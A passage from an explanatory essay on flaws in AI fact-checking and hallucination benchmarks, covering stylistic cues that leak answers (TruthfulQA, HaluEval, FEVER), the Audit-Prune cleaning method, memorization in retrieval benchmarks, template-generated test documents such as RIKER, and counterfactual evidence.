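Accuracy may understate how much the wording still gives away. Suppose a word raises the chance that a claim is refuted from 39% to 45%. The best guess is still "supported", so accuracy doesn't change, even though the word carries information. Aly and colleagues also found that claims altered from earlier ones were more often refuted, which they attributed to negations and swapped names. Still, FEVEROUS is good evidence that human writers can produce false claims without obvious giveaways if someone checks for giveaways during the writing.

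### Test-taking tricks in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has a similar problem, partly because its designers meant it for free-form answers. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) explains that many of its reference answers paraphrase one another because a grader needs to recognise the same answer in different words. In the first multiple-choice version, which usually has one true answer and four or five false ones, those paraphrases become clues. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options include "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", which mean the same thing. Only one option can be right, so both must be wrong.

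In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) and Mark Kurzeja combined this trick with picking the odd one out. On a sample of 256 questions, someone who applied both tricks perfectly and then guessed among the remaining options would get 79.6% without seeing the questions. When Turner had a Gemini model apply the tricks, it got about 67%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

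Lin, Chua and Evans responded with a version that has only two options. For each question, they hand-picked a false answer that states the misconception and, where possible, resembles the true answer in length and format. They also argue that models had not exploited the tricks much, since nearly all models score higher with two options than with the full list. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because guessing gets 50% with two options and about 20% with five, so scores could easily rise even if the models had been using the extra options as clues.

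The two-option version has its own cues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, and it got 83% right.

But that 83% does not measure style alone, because a model can often infer the question from the answer. In one TruthfulQA pair, the true answer is that watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system, and the false one is that watermelons grow in your stomach. A model trained on much of the web can choose between them without seeing the question. To measure style separately, researchers need a classifier without world knowledge.

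### Six features and a simple classifier

Namjoo and colleagues gave their classifier only six numbers about each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- how many hedges, such as "probably", it has per word
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- what share of its words are distinct.

"No, Sydney is not the capital" opens with a negation and contains two negation words and no hedges. Its six words are all different and average about 3.8 letters. Nobody could tell from these features whether the sentence is true.

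The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 z_1+\dots+\beta_6 z_6)}}$$

Each z is a feature measured in standard deviations from its average, and the βs are weights learned in training. Namjoo and colleagues took 790 TruthfulQA questions, each with one true and one false answer, and divided them into five groups, or folds. They trained the classifier on four folds, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each fold had been the test set. Both answers to a question went into the same fold, so they never tested the classifier on one answer after training it on the other.

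The classifier classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. Most of this performance comes from negation. Namjoo and colleagues report that 25% of true answers on TruthfulQA open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. Length matters much less, since true answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6.

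The gap between this 68.9% and the 83% from Chandak and colleagues could come from knowledge, from subtler features of style, or from both.

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on 13 other benchmarks, and two tests of hallucination did worse than TruthfulQA. The first is the question-answering part of HaluEval. According to *aiXamine*, it builds on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. *HaluEval* (2023) describes how ChatGPT generated the false answers, which were then filtered. The original answers are often just a name or a date, while ChatGPT tended to write a sentence, which explains the averages of 2.3 and 11.2 words mentioned earlier. The six features separate true from false answers with an AUC of 0.973, but this dropped to 0.544 when Namjoo and colleagues removed the features for length and regularity of wording.

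Length alone is enough to tell most of HaluEval's false answers from its true ones. TurnTrout found that calling every answer longer than about 27 characters a hallucination gives 93.3% accuracy. The HaluEval paper warns that people might misuse the false answers because they look "highly similar" to the true ones, and they may be similar in content.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, scored only 62.6% on the same task even though it was also given the question and relevant background, so it can't have been relying on length. The risk of relying on length is greater for models that learn from examples of the benchmark, since they can pick up the shortcut from those examples.

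The same leak can affect other benchmarks that reuse the data. HaluBench, another hallucination test, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 items and their labels from HaluEval's question-answering part. On those items, Namjoo and colleagues got an AUC of 0.971 without using the question or the supporting passage.

The other test that did worse than TruthfulQA is the medical benchmark MedHallu, with an AUC of 0.821. Word count alone gives 0.710, so trimming the answers to equal length would probably not fully fix the problem.

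PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, are at the low end, with AUCs of 0.509 and 0.525. We can learn little from BoolQ's score about how to write good false answers, because its answers are only "yes" and "no", so Namjoo and colleagues had to audit the questions instead.

### Different authors or different instructions

HaluEval and MedHallu suggest a simple explanation for the worst leaks, which is that people wrote the true answers and a model wrote the false ones. If this is right, the trouble lies in the mismatch and not in model-written text as such. Some of the benchmarks in the audit allow a rough comparison:

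| Benchmark | Who wrote the true texts | Who wrote the false texts | AUC with six features |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | People | ChatGPT | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | People | A language model | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Researchers | The same researchers | 0.715 |
| SelfCheckGPT | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 0.580 |
| FEVER | Annotators | The same annotators | 0.578 |

The two benchmarks with different authors leak the most. SelfCheckGPT leaks little, even though it consists entirely of sentences from biographies by GPT-3, which people then labelled as accurate or inaccurate. Nobody had told GPT-3 to write falsehoods, and its mistakes came in the same kinds of sentences as its correct statements. These benchmarks also differ in topic, length and format, so the table isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the idea that model prose always reveals the answer.

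TruthfulQA shows, though, that wording can give away the answer even when the right and wrong options have the same author, and so do other results from Chandak and colleagues. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that includes many from human exams, their classifier saw only the answer options and got 39%, where guessing gets 25%. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, for a total of ten, and there the classifier got 41%, where guessing gets 10%. This fits the explanation that a mismatch between authors gives away the answer. But in a version of MMLU made with a tool called YourBench, a model wrote the questions and all the options, and the classifier got 61%. If only a difference in authors mattered, it should have scored close to chance on this version.

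Part of that 61% may reflect knowledge, since the classifier is a language model and may have recognised true statements. But a single author can plausibly leave clues in the wording too. A model asked to write one correct answer and several plausible wrong ones follows different instructions for the two kinds. FEVER's annotators restated a fact in one claim and negated it in the next. I therefore think the clues come from producing true and false text in different ways, and using different authors is the most extreme case of this.

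On this view, LLM-Oasis removes the most obvious cue by having GPT-4 write both passages, but other cues may remain because only one passage had to include an altered claim. A more direct test would be to use ChatGPT to rewrite HaluEval's short human answers as full sentences, check that they are still correct, and run the audit again. If the AUC fell to about 0.5, the mismatch between the human and ChatGPT answers would explain the original result. If it stayed well above 0.5, the instruction to write a falsehood would be affecting the wording separately from that mismatch.

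### Removing the pairs that leak most

Namjoo and colleagues also propose a repair called Audit-Prune, which deletes question pairs until the six features barely separate true answers from false ones. It gives each pair i a score:

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

Here Δz with subscripts i and f is the true answer's value for feature f minus the false answer's value, in standard deviations. Δz with a bar is the same difference between the averages of all true and all false answers. The weight β comes from the logistic regression. The last factor is 1 if the pair's difference has the same sign as the barred difference and 0 if it has the opposite sign. A pair scores high if its answers differ a lot, in the usual direction, on features the classifier weights heavily.

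For example, suppose that true answers tend to have more negations and more words than false ones, and that the weights are 1.0 for negation and 0.2 for length. In one pair, the true answer is 2 standard deviations higher on negation and 0.5 higher on length, so the pair's score is 1.0 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.1. In another, the true answer is 1 standard deviation lower on negation and 1.5 higher on length. Negation adds nothing to this pair's score because it goes against the trend, so the score is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Audit-Prune would delete the first pair and keep the second, which helps to hide the pattern.

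The full procedure has three steps:

1. Delete the pair with the highest score.
2. Retrain the classifier on the remaining pairs, recompute the scores and the AUC, and go back to step 1 unless the AUC has reached the target.
3. Go through the deleted pairs and restore any that leave the AUC at or below the target. Repeat until a full pass restores nothing.

Retraining matters because the cues change as pairs are deleted. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and deleted them in order of score, they couldn't get the AUC below 0.583. With retraining and a target of 0.53, they kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 they had deleted and then restored, and called the result TruthfulQA-476. Its AUC is 0.528 (95% confidence interval 0.503 to 0.557), so faint cues remain.

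The search does not find the largest possible set. With a target of 0.56 it kept 536 pairs, but with the looser target of 0.57 it kept only 497. A better search could probably keep more questions.

Losing 40% of a benchmark might also change which models do well on it. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models by their accuracy on the 476 remaining pairs and on all 790. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.915, where 1 means the order is identical. For 50 random subsets of 476 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.961 and was below 0.915 in 8% of cases. Audit-Prune therefore changes the ranking more than a typical random cut does, but the difference could be due to chance. Some change would be welcome if certain models had been gaining from the cues. The largest of the 14 models has 14 billion parameters, so we can infer little from this comparison about today's leading models.

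An older method, AFLite, also deletes the items that are easiest for classifiers to predict. It trains many classifiers on embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. Namjoo and colleagues used 64 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the pairs, and deleted the ten most predictable pairs in each round. With 476 pairs left, the AUC on the six features was 0.603 for AFLite, 0.528 for Audit-Prune and 0.715 for random deletion.

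This comparison favours Audit-Prune because it uses the same six features that Audit-Prune is designed to balance. AFLite may have removed other cues that the six features don't measure. It may also have removed good questions, since embeddings represent meaning as well as style. Running a choices-only classifier like the one from Chandak and colleagues on both cleaned sets would be a fairer comparison.

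### Training on the cleaned set

To test whether the cues mislead classifiers trained on TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, write two new sets of question pairs. GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers were really true and false, and the researchers checked every remaining pair against written sources. This left 131 pairs in each set.

The surface-inverted set reverses the usual cues. Its false answers open with a negation, contain a hedge and run to 13 to 18 words, while its true answers are plain statements of 7 to 10 words. For a question about whether juice cleanses can detox your body, the true answer is that healthy organs remove toxins without special diets, and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". For the natural set, Claude wrote answers to ordinary factual questions, with instructions not to think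 about negation, hedging or length.

The researchers fed TruthfulQA answers to nine existing language models, recorded the numbers each model produced for them, and trained a logistic regression on those numbers to recognise true answers. They did this with all 790 pairs, with random sets of 476 and with the cleaned 476. The averages over the nine models are as follows, where guessing gets 50%:

| Trained on | Surface-inverted pairs | Natural pairs |
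|---|---|---|
| All 790 pairs | 49% | 63% |
| Random 476 pairs | 43% | 61% |
| Cleaned 476 pairs | 59% | 61% |

Cleaning raised accuracy on the inverted pairs and lowered it only slightly on the natural ones. Most of that drop seems to come from having fewer pairs to train on, since the random sets did about equally badly. The gains varied a lot between models. Accuracy with Phi-3.5-mini rose from 44% to 58%, but with Llama-3.2-3B it rose from 27% to 45%, which is still worse than guessing. So even after cleaning, some classifiers had learned patterns that led to wrong answers. The same risk applies to a truth detector or retriever trained on text with strong surface cues.

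Both new sets have weaknesses. A separate automatic check flagged 40 of 111 inverted pairs because the restyled false answer no longer made quite the same claim as the plain version. Namjoo and colleagues kept these pairs, since the answers were still false.

The natural set also has style cues. A classifier trained on the cleaned TruthfulQA pairs, using only the six features, picked the true answer in 67.9% of natural pairs. Claude wrote both answers in each pair and was told to ignore style, yet the true and false answers still differ in style. This is another sign that using a single author does not prevent leakage.

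### When "no" is the right answer

Some of what the audit counts as leakage is there for a good reason. Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA around misconceptions, and the right reply to a misconception is often "no". A superstition is a belief that something will happen, so it makes sense that "nothing" never occurs in a false answer. Namjoo and colleagues accept this point, but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, negation shouldn't reveal so much about which answers are true.

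I think they are right about the measurement, even though the negations are not a sign of careless writing. A model that habitually contradicts people would do well on these questions, and we couldn't tell it from a model that knows the facts by the score alone.

Deleting pairs to deal with this removes far more questions on some topics than on others. TruthfulQA-476 keeps 14 of 16 questions about misquotations but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 6 of 21 about myths and fairytales, so a model's score on it depends less on the kinds of belief the benchmark was meant to cover. Adding questions whose surprising answer is "yes" would weaken the cue without removing any. For example, a question could ask whether a chicken has ever lived for more than a year after losing most of its head, since one in Colorado lived for 18 months.

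It is also hard to write false answers that contain natural negations. When Namjoo and colleagues first asked Claude for them, some were true, because a sentence such as "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" denies the myth instead of asserting it. They had to rewrite the prompt so that the negation applied to something else. The resulting sentences are false but rather odd, and a classifier that fails on them might do better on falsehoods people would actually write.

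### What a low audit score leaves open

FEVER shows how much a six-feature audit can miss. The six features classify its supported and refuted claims with only 54.8% accuracy. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* left out the "not enough info" label and reported 79.09% accuracy for RoBERTa, which was also given only the claims. Some of that difference probably comes from RoBERTa's factual knowledge, but the audit's list of 14 negation words also omits "failed to", "refused to" and "yet to", which are among the phrases that signal false claims in FEVER.

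A benchmark filtered to resist one kind of probe may still be vulnerable to another. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, that its designers selected partly to reduce such shortcuts. It does seem less exploitable when researchers prompt a model with only the options. But when Chandak and colleagues trained their classifier on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

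The audit also scores each answer separately, so it can't detect cues that depend on comparing options, such as the two paraphrases about "Puff the Magic Dragon". It can't detect cues that appear only when the question and answer are read together, either. Its word lists are in English, and other languages would need their own.

Audit-Prune does not address knowledge leakage, because the 476 remaining pairs come unchanged from a public benchmark that a model may have seen in training.

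## What models already know before they read the evidence

A model can get full marks on a grounding test from memory, even if the wording contains no clues. This can happen in two ways, depending on who wrote the evidence.

The tested model may have memorized a human-written page during training. When the evidence is generated, the model that wrote it and the tested model probably trained on much of the same text, so the tested model may give the same answer as the passage even without being shown it, including where the passage is wrong. An error that both models make can then be taken as correct.

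### Questions that models answer without the documents

The simplest check is to ask the questions with no documents attached. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, did this with three benchmarks for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA draw on Wikipedia, and their questions require facts from several passages, such as the birthplace of a film's director. QASC covers school science. Closed-book accuracy was high on all three:

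| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50% | 46% | 31% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 63% | 39% | 40% |
| QASC | 75% | 82% | 77% |

The exact fractions fit samples of only 70 to 100 questions, so a ten-point gap between two models could be chance, but the general level is clear enough. With the right documents, the same models scored between 81% and 99%.

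When a model can answer most of a test's questions without documents, the test can't show much difference between a good search system and a bad one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 82% on QASC with no documents and 99% with the right ones. With a search system that returned nothing useful, it might still score about 82%, so the scores for all systems would be within 17 points of each other.

Memory can also make a model's answers look better than the retrieved text alone would. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) compares answers to scientific questions and reports that leading models scored higher on similarity to the reference answers. Its diagnostics traced this advantage to what the models remembered rather than to the documents they had retrieved.

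### What the gain from documents measures

Closed-book accuracy does not settle how much a model used the documents. Suppose again that a model gets 70 of 100 questions right without documents and 85 with them. A comparison of the two runs, question by question, might give these counts:

| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without documents | 66 | 4 | 70 |
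| Wrong without documents | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

With the documents, the model corrected 19 wrong answers but changed 4 correct ones to wrong, for a net gain of 15. Perhaps it got those 4 wrong because a passage mentioned two cities and it picked the wrong one.

That gain understates how much the model used the evidence if it read the answer in the document for some of the 66 questions it could also answer from memory. A careful reader who already knew a lot of geography would produce the same table. If the model read every answer in the documents, it took 85 answers from them rather than 15.

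The gain can also overstate how much the model used the evidence. Without documents, the model may have declined to answer 8 of the 19 questions because it wasn't sure, though it would have got them right if pressed. It may then have answered them from memory once it had a document on roughly the right topic. In that case, the documents supplied only 11 of the 19 answers. Depending on how the model reached its answers, the documents supplied as few as 11 of the 85 correct answers or as many as all 85.

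Liu and colleagues judge benchmarks by two numbers:

$$\text{leakage error} = A_{\text{none}}, \qquad \text{answerability accuracy} = A_{\text{gold}} - A_{\text{none}}$$

A_none is accuracy without documents, and A_gold is accuracy with the right ones. Ideally, A_none is low and A_gold is high. A model with a closed-book accuracy of 70% can gain at most 30 points from the documents, so a gain of 15 points closes half of the gap. That fraction is a fairer measure of what the documents added than the raw gain.

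Researchers can also check a model's knowledge one question at a time. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tests whether misleading documents can override a correct answer from GPT-4o or the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each model first answered from its own knowledge only, and the test used only the questions it got right. This rules out ignorance as the reason for a later mistake, although a single correct answer may be a lucky guess.

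The clearest test uses questions for which memory and the documents call for different responses. Designers can use counterfactual evidence, which supports a false answer, or leave the answer out of the documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls questions of the second kind knowledge-gap canaries. The model should respond that the documents don't contain the answer, so even a factually correct answer counts as a leak from memory. The RAG systems in the paper's comparison differed about sixfold in how often they answered anyway, and they differed more in this than in accuracy. Canaries don't show whether a model reads a document that does contain the answer, so they complement the closed-book run.

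### When the writer of a passage remembers the evidence

A model's memorized knowledge matters even when the text it generates is used only to find real evidence. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* tests two methods that generate a passage about a claim and then search with it.

Query2doc joins the passage to five copies of the claim and looks for documents that share words with the result. HyDE turns the claim c and the passage d into embeddings and averages them:

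$$v = \frac{g(c)+g(d)}{2}$$

These search methods have a model write a passage, then look for documents with similar embeddings. Their users assume that the passage is hypothetical, and that it may contain errors but resembles real evidence closely enough for the search to find that evidence. The researchers suspected that the models were instead writing down evidence they remembered.

The systems had to find evidence on 6,666 FEVER claims among 5.4 million Wikipedia documents, on 693 SciFact claims among 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers, and on 3,563 AVeriTeC claims among 2.6 million web documents. Seven models wrote the passages: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers generated the passages eight times and averaged the results.

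They looked for leakage in three steps:

1. Split each passage into sentences and drop any that only repeat the claim.
2. Pair each remaining sentence with each piece of gold evidence, the evidence that human annotators had chosen or written for the claim. GPT-4o-mini judges whether the gold evidence entails the sentence, contradicts it or does neither.
3. Call the claim "matched" if the gold evidence entails at least one sentence.

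Depending on the model and method, 68.5% to 83.5% of FEVER claims were matched, compared with 27.6% to 59.1% for SciFact and 37.4% to 68.0% for AVeriTeC. This fits the idea that models remember the evidence, since they are likely to know Wikipedia (FEVER's source) better than scientific abstracts (SciFact) or recent web pages (AVeriTeC).

The next table gives the results with passages by GPT-4o-mini. The numbers are the percentage of the gold evidence among the first five documents found:

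| Benchmark and method | Claim only, all claims | With passage, all claims | With passage, matched claims | With passage, unmatched claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 50.8 |

For AVeriTeC, people wrote the gold evidence in their own words, so the researchers measured how similar the retrieved sentences were to it. HyDE raised the similarity score from 17.6 to 18.7 overall. It scored 19.8 on matched claims and 16.4 on unmatched ones.

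Better retrieval also led to slightly better verdicts. GPT-4o-mini judged each claim from the five pieces of evidence. On FEVER, Query2doc raised GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 from 54.0 to 55.6. With Query2doc, the score was 58.4 for matched claims and 44.9 for unmatched ones.

The passages may help even when the model doesn't remember the evidence. Unmatched claims could still score below "claim only", because the "claim only" scores cover all claims and unmatched claims may be harder. Suppose a plain search finds 35% of the evidence for well-known topics and 15% for obscure ones, and there are equally many claims of each kind, so the average is 25%. If generated passages add 5 points everywhere, and models produce matching sentences only for well-known topics, matched claims score 40% and unmatched ones 20%. The unmatched claims score below the 25% average, although the passages helped them as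 much as the others. Separate "claim only" scores for matched and unmatched claims would settle whether the passages help or harm each group.

The results also vary more between models than the table shows. On FEVER with HyDE, four of the seven models found more evidence for unmatched claims than the plain search found for all claims. The figures were 30.4% for Llama 3.1 70B and 26.8% for the plain search.

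The matching test has weaknesses too. A vague sentence can count as a match without repeating the fact that matters. For example, gold evidence that someone is an English actor entails the sentence that he is an actor. GPT-4o-mini also misjudges some pairs, with an F1 of 0.8 on 200 pairs that two of the researchers labelled by hand. But a larger manual check, in which two researchers read passages for 500 AVeriTeC claims, supports the main pattern. Matched claims again did better, and the researchers marked 50.8% of the Query2doc passages and 59.6% of the HyDE passages as containing gold evidence, close to the automatic results.

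The results make it likely that memory of training data contributes to the gains, but they don't show how much, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that it caused them. If memory contributes a lot, these methods will do worse on claims about recent or obscure events, which are often the ones fact-checkers need help with.

### Mistakes that pass into generated evidence

Models have also memorized claims that were never true. In *Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 claims from AVeriTeC and had it write evidence, a verdict and an explanation. One false claim was that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs to refuse a part in an Apple commercial. GPT-3.5 described a widely circulated letter, dated 17 October 1998 and addressed to Jobs as co-founder of Apple.

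The letter comes from a satirical article published in 2011. GPT-3.5 wrote that the letter "is claimed" to be by Connery but did not mention the satire. According to Cao and colleagues, it treated the letter as real and got the verdict wrong.

A test that used this passage as evidence would mark a model correct for treating the letter as real and wrong for recognising the joke. A closed-book run wouldn't expose the error, because a model that treated the letter as real would appear to know the answer already. Comparing the passage with human-written evidence might not reveal it either. GPT-3.5's evidence was on average very similar to the human evidence, at 0.86 on a measure where 1 means identical in direction, and a passage that leaves out the satire can still share most of its content with a correct one. Finding the error requires checking the claim against an independent source.

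GPT-3.5 reached 51.8% accuracy with evidence it generated itself. With human-written evidence, it reached 56.6% under a basic prompt and up to 72.4% under more elaborate ones. Bad evidence doesn't account for all of the difference, because the model had to do three tasks in one response when it generated its own evidence.

Telling the model that writes a test to avoid familiar facts only partly prevents the tested models from answering from memory. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write questions, documents and answers from scratch. They told it to use entirely different people, places and facts, and to write questions that nobody could answer without the documents. The three tested models still answered between 18% and 53% of the questions correctly without the documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42% closed-book on the new version of 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 39% on the original.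 Liu and colleagues explain that generated questions often reuse well-known names.

### New, private and invented documents

Designers can avoid these problems by using facts that no model could have learned. Documents published after a model's training are the most natural choice, since people wrote them for real readers. But they stop working once newer models train on them. Someone then has to find and label new documents, and scores from different years are hard to compare because the questions have changed.

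New documents also repeat old facts. A model can name Australia's capital without reading an article about this morning's budget debate in Canberra, so every question has to be about something new. This conflicts with the rule Cheng and colleagues used for FACTS Search, which favours answers that will hold for five years. Stable answers keep the answer key valid for longer, but models also have more time to learn them.

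Private documents, such as a company's contracts, stay useful as test evidence while they stay private. However, outsiders can't check the answer key or repeat the test, and the owner must trust every company whose model reads the files. Contracts also follow common forms, so a model may correctly guess a 30-day notice period without reading the contract. Keeping only the questions private, as FACTS Grounding does for half of its prompts, gives less protection against models already knowing the evidence.

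Invented facts are the easiest to replace with new ones. Liu and colleagues' method, SeedRG, starts with an existing question and its documents. A language model replaces each name with an unfamiliar one of the same kind, such as one composer with another, throughout the question, documents and answer. The software then runs the new question through a model three times without the documents, and tries other names if any response contains the answer. It also checks that the facts still connect in the same way, so that the new question needs the same steps of reasoning.

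This lowered closed-book accuracy to between 1% and 17%, a reduction of 67% to 97%. The paper's abstract overstates the smallest reduction, giving it as 78%.

Accuracy with the right documents also fell in every case. GPT-5 dropped from 84% to 43% on HotpotQA. The new version is still better by Liu and colleagues' measure, because the gain from documents rose from 34 points to 42. But the documents closed only 42% of the gap between GPT-5's closed-book accuracy and a perfect score, down from 68%. Some rewritten questions may be confusing or broken, or GPT-5 may have been using its memory to make sense of the original documents. People would have to try a sample of the new questions to find out which.

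*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes a similar method, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the names. The resulting test has 7,173 items, each with five documents. To check that the new names blocked recall, the designers ran the answerable questions without documents. This check is worth repeating for every tested model, since the new names may block recall in one model but not in another.

### RIKER's documents from a database

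Replacing names still relies on a language model to choose them. RIKER, short for Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating, creates its documents without one. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes the process:

1. A program invents people, companies, addresses, dates and amounts and stores them in a database.
2. It fills templates with these facts to make leases, reports by sales agents and staff evaluations. The templates vary in tone, in the order of sections and in standard clauses.
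3. It derives questions and answers from the database, so nobody has to read the documents to write an answer key.

The same invented people appear throughout RIKER's documents. An agent who arranges a lease may also write a report about a client and receive a staff evaluation. RIKER can therefore include questions that require facts from many documents, such as what the total monthly rent is across one landlord's leases. A database query gives the exact answer, and a program grades responses against that answer without a judge model.

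About a tenth of the questions in the original study have no answer in the documents. They are about a landlord who doesn't exist, for example, or the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. Roig calls a specific answer to such a question a fabrication. These questions measure how readily a model makes things up. Unlike the canaries, they can't prompt the model to recall a true fact, because the people and leases are invented.

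Roig also tested whether the scores depend on which facts the program invents. Four models answered questions on four collections made with the same settings. The scores of the two best models varied by 1.5 points and those of the weakest by 6.1, and the ranking was essentially the same each time. If one collection leaks into training data, a designer can therefore make another that gives similar scores.

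Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, then used RIKER on a much larger scale, testing 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens of text. Roig ran each model at four temperatures, which control how random the output is, with eight runs per setting. The study also compared three kinds of hardware and found little difference between them.

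The 4,264 runs used 172 billion tokens. Almost all were input tokens, because the models reread the same documents for each question. The total therefore reflects how often Roig repeated the tests much more than how varied the documents are.

Fabrication rates rose with the amount of text. The table shows each model at the temperature where it fabricated least:

| Amount of text | Models tested | Lowest rate | Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | GLM 4.6 |
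|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7.04% | 7.04% |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7.99% | 13.75% |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B) | 10.25% | 69.53% |

The lowest rate overstates the effect of length between the last two rows because GLM 4.5 was not run on the longest test. The last two columns are more informative because they show results for the same model. Even with the shortest text, the typical model invented an answer to about one in four of these questions. Users are likely to see higher rates because they won't know in advance which temperature suits their model.

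Models that are good at finding facts may still invent them. With the shortest text, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 91% and 90% of the questions about a single document. Their fabrication rates were 3.37% and 49.50%, respectively. A test with only answerable questions would have given them similar scores.

The study covers only English documents and open models available in late 2025, none of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, the company that developed the test, and notes that nobody has yet replicated the findings with another method.

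### What template text loses

Roig accepts that a good score on RIKER doesn't guarantee good results with real documents, but argues that a system that fails on RIKER will fail on real documents too. The second claim is too strong. The smallest collection in the original study has 56 staff evaluations made from the same set of templates. A model might confuse them more easily than 56 real ones, where each manager writes in a different style about different events.

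In other ways, template-generated documents are too easy. The program takes every fact from one consistent database, so the documents never contradict each other by accident. Real leases have amendments that replace earlier clauses, and the same company may appear under two names. Writers also leave out what they expect readers to know. A test with only invented facts can't measure how well a model combines a document with background knowledge, which is often what people want from it.

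Changing the names and amounts can leave the sentences the same. Roig warns that a generator with too little variety gives little or no protection against leakage. A model trained on earlier collections could learn where a template usually states the rent, even if it has never seen the new figure. A model can also guess which of two landlords has more leases and have a 50% chance of being right, so a closed-book run is useful even when all the facts are invented.

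A language model could rewrite the templates as more natural prose, but it might change a date or add a plausible clause that isn't in the database. A program could check the names and amounts, but people would still have to look for added claims.

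## How the writing of false evidence changes what models accept

Invented facts like RIKER's keep a model from answering from memory, so they can't show what it does when its memory conflicts with a document. Testing that requires counterfactual evidence, such as a document that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The answer "Canberra" then suggests that the model relied on memory, while "Sydney" suggests that it relied on the document.

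Whether models accept a false document depends a great deal on how it is written. The same models can reject one kind of false passage and accept another.

### Two ways to contradict a model

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the effects of two kinds of contradicting passage on eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of their questions came from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 template-based questions built from Wikidata, such as who produced a certain film. They also used StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions take several steps of reasoning.

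The researchers needed to know each model's own answers before they could give it documents that contradicted them. They asked it every question with no documents and had it give an answer along with a paragraph of background. They dropped questions on which the model abstained but kept wrong answers, because a wrong answer can be as hard to change as a right one. ChatGPT answered 44.6% of the PopQA questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly.

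Next they picked a rival answer, which was another name of the same type if the model had been right and the correct answer if it had been wrong. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting the rival. For one question, it had to argue that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France. It wrote that the French government's website lists Néma as the capital and that the royal palace is there.

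Two checks removed unsuitable items:

- The entailment check used a separate classifier to judge whether each passage really supports its answer. Xie and colleagues looked through 200 examples by hand and found the classifier right on 99%.
- The consistency check gave the model its own background paragraph as evidence and asked the question again. If the answer changed, the model probably didn't hold it firmly, and the question was out. ChatGPT changed 4.7% of its PopQA answers and Vicuna-33B, an open model, 16.6%.

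These steps left 7,947 PopQA questions for ChatGPT but only 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. Each model was therefore tested on a somewhat different set of questions, limited to those it answered consistently and for which ChatGPT had produced a clear passage contradicting the model's answer.

The older method, entity substitution, replaces the name of the answer with another name and changes nothing else. Xie and colleagues applied it to background paragraphs the models had written. In their example, a sentence about Washington D.C. is changed to say that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. Given this sentence, ChatGPT still named Washington D.C. as the capital.

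To make scoring easy, the models had to choose between their original answer, the rival answer and "uncertain". The memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

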